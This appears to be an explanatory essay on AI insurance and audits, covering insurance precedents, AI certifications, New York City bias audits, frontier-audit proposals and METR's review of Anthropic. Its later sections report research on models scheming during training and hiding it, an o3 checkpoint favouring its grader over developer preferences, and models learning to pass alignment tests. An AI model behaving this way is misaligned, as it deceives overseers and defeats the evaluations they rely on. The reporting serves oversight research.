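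Trout also cites studies that support the skeptics. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in 2006 that insurers of directors and officers often fail to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct. Shauhin Talesh found in 2015 that insurers who cover discrimination suits mainly coach employers to avoid being sued. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which did not fund the article.

Both sides think insurance sometimes, but not always, makes people safer. They disagree about how often, which makes the individual cases important.

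### Wiring, anesthesia and cars

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, according to Trout and colleagues. A property insurer pays for a fire whoever caused it, so insurers had reason to worry about bad wiring even where nobody could sue. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) describes how property insurers paid for safety standards and for certificates showing that equipment met them. The law did not yet have such standards. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted many of the insurance industry's fire standards as the state of the art.

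It is much harder to say how many fires they prevented. Manufacturers would have learned to make safer equipment anyway, and owners with fire insurance had less to lose from bad wiring. A good estimate would need fire rates from the same years for similar buildings, some with certified equipment and some with uncertified equipment.

The Closed Claims Project used insurers' records to make anesthesia safer. A closed claim is one the insurer has finished handling, and its file usually explains in detail how the patient was harmed. A single hospital has too few of these accidents to see a pattern, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to keep them quiet. The project pooled the claims, and Trout and colleagues credit the resulting best practices with making insurance easier to get and helping to reduce deaths sharply.

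Insurers supplied the files, but doctors had to study them and change how they worked. Monitors that warn when a patient is short of oxygen were also spreading through operating rooms in the 1980s, and would have saved lives even without the project. The files left out all the operations that went well, so they could show how patients got hurt but not how often.

Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models and publishes ratings. Trout's 2026 article says that these ratings, and insurers' lobbying for airbags, contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But Trout dates this work to after the Second World War, so part of the fall came before it. Roads, seat belts and emergency medicine also improved, and the 90% figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers. In a fall from 100 deaths to 10, insurers would have prevented 40 if the other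 changes alone would have cut deaths to 50, but only two if those changes would have cut them to 12.

The ratings fill a gap that lawsuits leave. Buyers have reason to distrust a carmaker's own safety claims, while insurers save money on safer cars whoever makes them. The institute also rates headlights, and a study that Trout cites found that the ratings matched nighttime crash rates. This is good evidence that the ratings measure real differences in safety, but it doesn't show how much they led carmakers to improve their headlights.

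In a study with a clearer design, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman looked at US drivers who let an insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, which alone would have made monitoring look effective, but Trout reports that those who signed up also became 30% safer. However, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence in 2004 that car insurance creates moral hazard. Jin and Vasserman measured the effect of monitoring on people who were already insured, so the 30% improvement might only offset carelessness that insurance had caused.

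Insurers' effect on workplace injuries is similarly hard to isolate. In the 1910s, US states began to make employers pay for injuries whether or not they were at fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. The new laws gave employers a reason to prevent injuries even without an insurer, so the fall can't all be due to insurers. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that safety improved when insurers based each employer's premium on its past claims, especially at larger firms. A small workshop may go years without an injury, so an insurer can learn little from its record.

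### What happened in cybersecurity

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance and the skeptics' main evidence. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces it to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Those people could then sue, and insurers began to cover the cost. A 2015 study put the average breached company's legal bill at $1.07 million, about six times the $170,000 it spent on notifying people.

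In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and offer discounts for them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, far faster than the government could write rules.

The cyber insurance market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers never learned which defenses to reward. The law mostly required companies to report only thefts of personal data, so other attacks stayed secret. Hackers also changed tactics as their targets improved their defenses, which made past claims a poor guide to future ones. Because lawyers kept information about breaches secret, even insurers' own files had gaps. Cyber insurers have only recently begun to pool their losses, through two consortiums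 that Trout mentions.

Insurers also struggled to check what their customers were doing. Most relied on long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could answer yes and still have an old account that needed only a password. A technical inspection might find that account, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers pressed insurers to limit their checks. An insurer that insisted on an inspection could lose the sale to one that didn't.

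Most cyber insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. Suppose two hospitals have the same revenue, and one spends $300,000 a year more on security. If both pay a premium of $40,000, the more careful hospital gets no reward from its insurer, which keeps the savings from any attack the hospital prevents.

Hackers use ransomware to lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers were unprepared for a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In 2022, ten years after the government's meeting with experts, President Biden signed a law requiring companies in critical sectors to report cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think the government could have started collecting this data twenty years earlier if it had not expected insurers to do it.

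Insurance that covers ransoms can attract attacks, a problem fire insurance doesn't have because fires don't target well-insured victims. If hackers know that a company has $5 million of ransom coverage, they have more reason to attack it and to hold out for the full amount. Logue, who co-wrote the optimistic article of 2012, later co-wrote *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance*. Insurers can sometimes limit this problem. Trout compares ransomware insurance with kidnap insurance, citing research on the kidnap market, where a few firms dominate and have found it easier to act together.

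The best evidence in insurers' favor is recent. Trout (2026) reports that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires. They have also agreed to require defenses such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers' fears about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard.

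That is plausible, because few companies would risk losing their insurance to avoid using login codes. But Riedenstein gives no adoption figures, and regulators and software companies were also pushing for login codes. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require them, but doubt that insurers can make sure customers set up and maintain the login system properly.

Trout also argues that insurers have priced cyber risk fairly well. In 2017, a year with two huge attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. Although this ratio is a good measure of insurers' finances, it doesn't measure security well. An insurer that collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims has a ratio of 70%. If it doubles its prices and the same attacks happen again, the ratio drops to 35% without any improvement in security.

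Trout reports that the ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and attributes the rise to the pandemic. Both the ratio and premiums later returned to their earlier levels, so claims must have fallen too. Better defenses may explain some of that drop, but higher deductibles and new exclusions would also reduce claims without stopping any attacks.

Trout argues that even crude premiums could also help, because companies pay more when they do more of a risky activity. The effect is probably small in cyber insurance. By Trout's figures, a typical policy costs 0.05% to 0.5% of its limit, so $10 million of coverage costs $5,000 to $50,000 a year. Few companies would cancel a new online service to save that amount.

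Cyber insurers have probably spread a few defenses that are easy to name and check, but there is little sign that they have rewarded good security in general. Settling the argument with Abraham and Schwarcz would require comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

### When insurers can help

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurance seems to make some industries safer but not others. He imagines a company that makes rational decisions, can pay any damages it owes and faces courts that work properly. This company already takes the right amount of care, so insurance can only make it more careless. Insurers can therefore improve safety only where something has distorted a company's incentives.

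The standard example is a judgment-proof company, such as the small clinic to which the nurse's review was worth only $15,000 a year. If the clinic were fully insured and the insurer passed on all the savings, the review would be worth $150,000 a year to it. But the clinic has little reason to buy that much insurance unless required to. Trout cites a study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that such requirements can improve safety.

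Richer companies can have distorted incentives too. A company that pays for safety research may see its rivals copy the results, so they all do too little of it. One company's disaster can damage a whole industry's reputation. Managers may leave before a rare accident happens, and overconfident founders may assume it never will. Some companies may also expect the government to rescue them.

Customers can correct some of this by refusing to buy dangerous products, but people who live near a chemical plant don't have that option. Trout therefore expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. Trout reads studies of pollution as fitting this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. For frequent, minor pollution, it helped a little at best and sometimes made companies more careless.

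Whether insurers reduce harm depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market. An insurer can afford to send engineers to one customer with a $200 million policy, but not to 2,000 customers with $100,000 policies. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above about $100 million.

Insurers are best at reducing risks when the law is clear and claims arrive soon after the mistake. Workers exposed to asbestos fell ill decades later, when raising their employer's premium could no longer protect them. If it is unclear who is liable, an insurer may save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents.

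Insurers that specialize in one industry tend to prevent more losses, and according to Trout even Abraham and Schwarcz accept this. Trout adds that most of the famous successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Members of a mutual share the cost of one another's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor each other.

Competition gives insurers a reason to find careful customers, but it also encouraged the light checks in cyber insurance. An insurer with a monopoly doesn't have to share the benefits of its safety research with rivals, and Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance in which monopolies invested more in prevention. But a monopoly may also want to keep standards low, because under negligence law, once one customer adopts a safeguard, courts may eventually expect it of the insurer's other customers too.

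The framework is mostly theoretical, and Trout doesn't estimate how large these effects are. Many of them push in opposite directions, so the framework could explain almost any result after the fact. It does at least identify which facts about AI companies matter.

### Deployers and frontier developers

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Deployers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lack good reasons to be careful | Mostly those too small to pay a large claim | Yes, for rare disasters |
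| A few large customers | No | Yes |
| Frequent claims to learn from | For everyday mistakes | Not for catastrophes |
| Clear law and a slow-changing risk | Rarely | No |
| Specialist insurers | A few | Mostly proposals |
| Policies large enough to justify close attention | Rarely | Only for part of the risk |

Among deployers, companies that run self-driving cars look the most likely to become safer through insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to predict self-driving car crashes, because the crashes happen in public and could become frequent enough to study. They expect less from insurance for chatbots and agents, whose mistakes vary more and are easier to hide. Most deployers are also small customers, so insurers will probably send them a questionnaire rather than an engineer. An insurer can ask deployers to have a person check the AI's work, but deployers can't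 fix the model they rent.

Frontier developers have more distorted incentives. Trout describes companies with optimistic founders and no experience of a major accident, racing for a market that a few winners may dominate. The 2025 article finds little evidence that the largest developers are judgment-proof, while the 2026 article warns that a big enough catastrophe would bankrupt them. Both can be true because a company with $60 billion could pay a $5 billion claim but not a $500 billion one.

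An insurer could study each frontier developer closely because there are so few, but this is only worthwhile if the insurer has enough money at stake. The highest figure reported for OpenAI's coverage was $300 million. Suppose a developer with that much coverage had a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion in damage, and its policy covered that kind of disaster. The expected harm would be $3 billion a year, but the insurer would expect to lose only $3 million. If the insurer paid $10 million a year for a safeguard that removed the danger completely, it would spend more than it saved.

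## What do AI auditors check, and what does a certificate show?

An insurer or customer that can't inspect an AI system can ask for an auditor's report on it. Suppose the hypothetical hospital asks its vendor for proof that the scheduling agent is safe, and the vendor sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. The hospital mainly wants to know whether the agent will recognize a heart attack. The ISO certificate covers how the vendor manages AI, and the SOC 2 report covers how it protects data. Only the AIUC-1 certificate involves tests of the agent, and those tests may not include a message about chest tightness.

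| What the auditor examines | Criteria | Main evidence | Period | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a company manages AI (ISO/IEC 42001) | An international standard | Documents, interviews, observation | Three years, with yearly checks | The management system conforms |
| Security controls (SOC 2, Type 2) | Accountants' criteria | Samples of records | Usually the past 3 to 12 months | The controls worked, in all material respects |
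| An AI agent (AIUC-1) | AIUC's own standard | Code, settings, logs, hostile tests | One year, with quarterly retests | The agent meets the standard |
| A hiring tool (New York City bias audit) | A formula with no pass mark | Data on whom the tool selects | One year | A set of ratios |
| A frontier developer (Illinois law, from 2028) | The developer's own safety framework | Internal records | One year | Substantial compliance, or material deviations |

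### A certificate for the company

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, choose safeguards and check that they work. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or forbid any kind of model, and the company decides how much risk to accept.

The audit has two stages. Auditors first review the company's documents and the design of its management system, then judge how well the system works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* says that the second stage usually takes one to three weeks, and that auditors typically interview staff and observe the company's processes.

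ISO, the international standards body, also publishes rules for the firms that issue these certificates. A checklist from India's accreditation board, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), quotes many of them. Certifiers may not advise the clients they certify on managing AI, data protection, information security or risk. Before an audit, they must ask each client what it can't show them, such as source code or raw data. If they can't audit properly without that material, they must postpone the audit. If they decide they can, they may certify the company without having read its source code.

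Every certificate must state that it does not authorize the company to label its products. The company can therefore advertise a certified management system but can't describe its AI agent as certified. The certifier also needs insurance, or something equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue, so a small certifier may find it expensive to certify a frontier developer.

### How a certified company can release a dangerous model

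Suppose a developer's written procedure requires staff to test every new model on 100 tasks involved in making a biological weapon. A model fails if it completes more than 20, and a named executive must then decide what to do. Auditors find that the latest model completed 12 and that staff followed the procedure, so the developer gets its certificate.

In September, a new model completes 45. The executive reads the result, orders extra filters and approves the release. The public then uses the model, which the auditors have never seen, for six months. When the auditors return the following March, they find a test, a record of the result and a decision by the right person, and the certificate remains valid.

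The auditors would have had grounds to object if staff had skipped the test or hidden the result. They might also question whether the filters were adequate, but the standard sets no minimum score for the model.

Many large AI companies have this certificate. The training company AI CERTs names Anthropic, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the holders. Anthropic also built Claude Mythos Preview, the model that can exploit unknown software flaws. This is consistent with holding the certificate, which concerns the company's process for handling such a model. For the hospital, the certificate is fair evidence that somebody at the vendor is in charge of AI risk, but weak evidence that the agent gives safe answers.

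### What an auditor's signature means

Accountants write SOC 2 reports, mostly for business customers of online software. They use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which are not specific to AI. The criteria always include security, and a company can add others, such as privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the company's controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period.

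An accountant auditing a vendor might choose some of its former employees and check that the vendor closed their accounts on time. A hospital that uses the vendor's AI agent then learns something about whether an ex-employee could still read patients' messages, but normally nothing about whether the agent understands those messages.

SOC 2 reports give reasonable assurance, which means the accountant collects enough evidence to sign a positive statement, such as "In our opinion, the controls operated effectively, in all material respects, from January to December." An error is material if it is big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and signs a negative statement, such as "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the controls did not operate effectively."

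The two sentences sound alike, but the evidence behind them can differ greatly. Suppose the vendor closed 5% of its former employees' accounts late. An accountant who checks five accounts has a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong, while one who checks 60 has a 5% chance. If neither finds a late account, both can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention, but only the accountant who checked 60 has much reason for confidence.

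Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms, sell both advice and assurance, and a product's name doesn't always make clear which it is. A firm that designs a client's AI policies, trains its board or lists the gaps it should close before an audit is giving advice. If the vendor claims that one of these firms reviewed its agent, the hospital should ask for the signed conclusion, the criteria and the dates, and not accept a slide presentation with the firm's logo instead.

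### Testing the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes closer to covering what the hospital wants to know. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit against the standard, says the auditor reviews the code, settings and logs of the agent as real customers use it. The agent must then be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance says the process takes most organizations about four to eight weeks.

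In AIUC-1 certification, the auditor collects evidence and writes reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests. BSI, a certification firm that also audits companies against ISO/IEC 42001, describes its part in AIUC-1 as an audit of operational controls. An auditor's name on the certificate therefore doesn't mean that the auditor tested the agent.

The security writer Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, whereas outside bodies accredit ISO certifiers. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent," so the vendor decides which agent to certify and which of its tools and data to include. The hospital's vendor could certify an agent that answers billing questions and display the certificate on a page selling the one that reads patients' messages. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, companies with several agents typically certify the riskiest one first.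 That would reduce the problem, but the hospital still needs to check which agent the certificate covers.

Unlike most products for deployers, AIUC-1 addresses catastrophic misuse. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require companies to "implement or document guardrails" against AI-enabled cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. The word "or" may allow a vendor that rents its model to document the developer's guardrails without adding any of its own. That seems reasonable for a scheduling agent, since the developer is better placed to stop the model from helping to build a weapon, but a written description doesn't show whether the guardrails work.

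### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires one kind of AI audit. Under its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates.

The auditor's main calculation is the "impact ratio." If a tool recommends 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women, the ratio for women is 18 divided by 30, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish that ratio and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

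The city left much of the rest to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. The rules also do not say whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They note that some of the auditors themselves have argued that the audits are not complete evaluations of hiring tools. For example, a tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless for finding good employees.

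For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 with a public audit (under 5%) and 13 with the required notice. The 373 without a public audit were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgment. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this. An employer whose recruiters make the final choice may conclude that the law does not apply. Outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that uses no AI or one that ignores the law.

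City officials had much the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

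The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This suggests that the city missed most of the potential violations, though it doesn't show that half the companies broke the law, because one company could account for several of the 17. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

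### What a frontier audit would need

A frontier developer is much harder to audit than a hiring tool. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote audits of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute wants to make these audits possible and does not plan to conduct them itself, apart from some pilots.

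The main proposal for AI auditing is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written in part by employees of AIUC and other organizations that could gain from more auditing. It proposes that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor might approve a public chatbot while the developer's engineers use a more capable version with fewer safeguards. The developer might also loosen a filter on the chatbot a week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat may still help to carry it out as one part of a larger system. And if a thief steals the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the thief can run it without the public product's filters.

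The auditors would therefore study the developer's models, decision-making and computing hardware. Hardware records can reveal work the developer didn't report. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 900,000 chip-days. If its reported projects account for only 600,000, the auditors can ask how the other 300,000 were used.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time | Access | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
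|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal records | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to draw out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Unredacted safety documents, sample training logs, interviews across the company | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision | Collusion, or tampering with hardware or monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
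| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The paper gives these costs with "very high uncertainty." Even so, money looks unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer.

The paper's sample conclusions show how the levels differ. At level 1, after three weeks of testing, an auditor might write that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." This resembles an accountant's limited assurance and, according to the paper, would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. At level 2, the auditor might report repeating the developer's tests and confirming that the developer followed its release rules.

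The paper recommends level 1 audits for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced developers. At both levels, the auditor can find sloppiness and honest mistakes but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. According to the paper, nobody can yet audit at the two higher levels, but this might be possible in 2027 if large investments begin soon.

### Repeating the audit as models change

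An auditor's conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes. Each conclusion would list its assumptions and lapse once one of them stopped being true, as the certificate in the bioweapon example would have done in September.

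Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outsiders to examine models even earlier, during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo argues that a model might scheme against its developers during training, then hide this better or appear to stop before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. It proposes giving outside evaluators access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to sell or otherwise provide such assessments itself.

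Apollo has some evidence that behavior changes during training. In one scenario, a late checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model chose pleasing its grader over following the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. But the run included no safety training, and the later checkpoint behaved worse, so a test at the end would have caught the problem. The result doesn't show that scheming becomes hidden before release.

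Evaluators have difficulty getting access even to a finished model. Developers don't want to hand over their weights, and evaluators don't want to reveal their test questions, because a developer could train a model on them. To address both concerns, AVERI and Google tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in August 2026 inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted questions and the model went in. The enclave kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI.

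Google DeepMind (2026) called this the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The "frontier class" label is generous, since Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and had been on general release for a year. MINT Research also notes that AVERI could not inspect all the code, that Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure, and that nobody published a safety score. The enclave added less than 5% to the computing cost, and the larger expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

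The pilot suggests that developers can let outsiders test a model in secret without handing the model over. But it involved only one model's answers to a set of questions, which is less than even a level 1 audit would cover.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. New York had planned a similar rule but dropped it after months of negotiation, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

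According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that payment can't depend on the result, and that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) sees a conflict of interest in letting developers select and pay the organizations that certify them, and the law does not remove it.

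Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI auditors are still proposing theirs. If there is no common standard by 2028, one auditor might spend three weeks reading documents while another spends six months repeating the developer's tests, and both could report substantial compliance.

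The audit also measures developers against frameworks they wrote themselves. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" will pass much more easily than one that promises to delay any model scoring above 20 on the bioweapon test. Lawyers who already worry about false advertising claims therefore have another reason to keep these promises modest.

In a July alert on the law, DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but the developer and the auditor may be the only parties that ever read it in full.

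## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the developer be relied on?

Under the Illinois law, a frontier developer will choose and pay its own auditor and give it the documents. If the developer dislikes this year's report, it could hire a different firm next year. A hospital that rents the model has no part in this, and neither do the people the model might hurt, who have the most reason to want a strict audit.

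Letting a developer choose and pay its auditor can produce lenient audits even without a bribe. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the job for five years. It suspects that the developer broke its own safety framework, but the evidence is arguable. A critical report might cost the auditor $1.5 million in future fees. If a lenient report would cost the auditor $10 million in lawsuits and lost clients if exposed, leniency is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 15%.

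Few auditors would make that calculation deliberately. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an auditor may honestly believe that ambiguous evidence favors the client.

### What pushes the other way

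Reputation may not be enough to keep an auditor strict. An auditor known for leniency should eventually lose the trust that makes its reports worth buying, but credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and their record is discouraging. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

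Concern for reputation gives auditors the least reason to be careful when the risk is a rare disaster. An auditor who wrongly passes a scheduling agent that mishandles one patient in 200 may hear about it within weeks. But if an auditor wrongly passes a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that no catastrophe happens for ten years. Liability has the same weakness, since nobody sues over a disaster that hasn't happened. Courts in many states also make it hard for anyone except the client to recover money over a careless audit.

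Accountants also face professional rules and inspections. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put the auditors of US public companies under a private, nonprofit overseer, which decides who may audit, investigates firms and fines them. That raises the chance that a bad audit will be exposed, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

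### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required certain heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could ban auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings.

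The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants in two industrial regions. For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, had a different kind of audit.

| | Ordinary audits | Experimental audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
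| Repeat readings to check the auditor | None the auditor knew of | Surprise visits for 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat readings, or back-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors of the ordinary plants often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%.

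The same audit firm reported more truthfully when the plant had no power to choose or pay it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the results held when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could have a plant's electricity cut off.

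The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business even with some back-checks. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a plant from paying an auditor extra on the side. And if the fee didn't cover the laboratory work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip it. The researchers also found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

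### Could AI audits copy it?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but their finding about auditors probably applies to AI to some extent, because an auditor who wants an AI developer to rehire them faces much the same temptation as one in Gujarat. A state could collect a fee from every frontier developer, assign auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests.

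The second team would have a harder job than the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The imaginary developer's model must not complete more than 20 of 100 bioweapon tasks. Suppose the first auditor reports 18 and the second team gets 31. A persistent gap like that in Gujarat would suggest the auditor was lying, but in an AI test the second team may have been better at drawing out what the model can do. Paying auditors for matching the second team's score might then reward the wrong auditor.

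Some of the most important questions don't have a score. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass such tests during training.

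Gujarat also had enough auditors for meaningful random assignment, with 42 firms in the first year. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* named three outside evaluators the company was working with: METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They have different specialties, so a state that needed an expert on a particular risk might have only one evaluator to assign.

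The pollution regulator also received the auditors' reports and could act on them. A better audit of a frontier developer would have less effect if no state official read the full report, as may happen in Illinois.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed recent outside examination of a frontier developer was voluntary. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, several METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a developer whose models help build their successors may gain dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them.

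METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer.

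METR published two documents on 5 November. One reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had released in August. In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) repeated this claim in a news article.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

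An auditor who only checked whether Anthropic's public statement was consistent with that indicator could have passed it, since 1.97 is less than two. METR objected to the impression the statement gave. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

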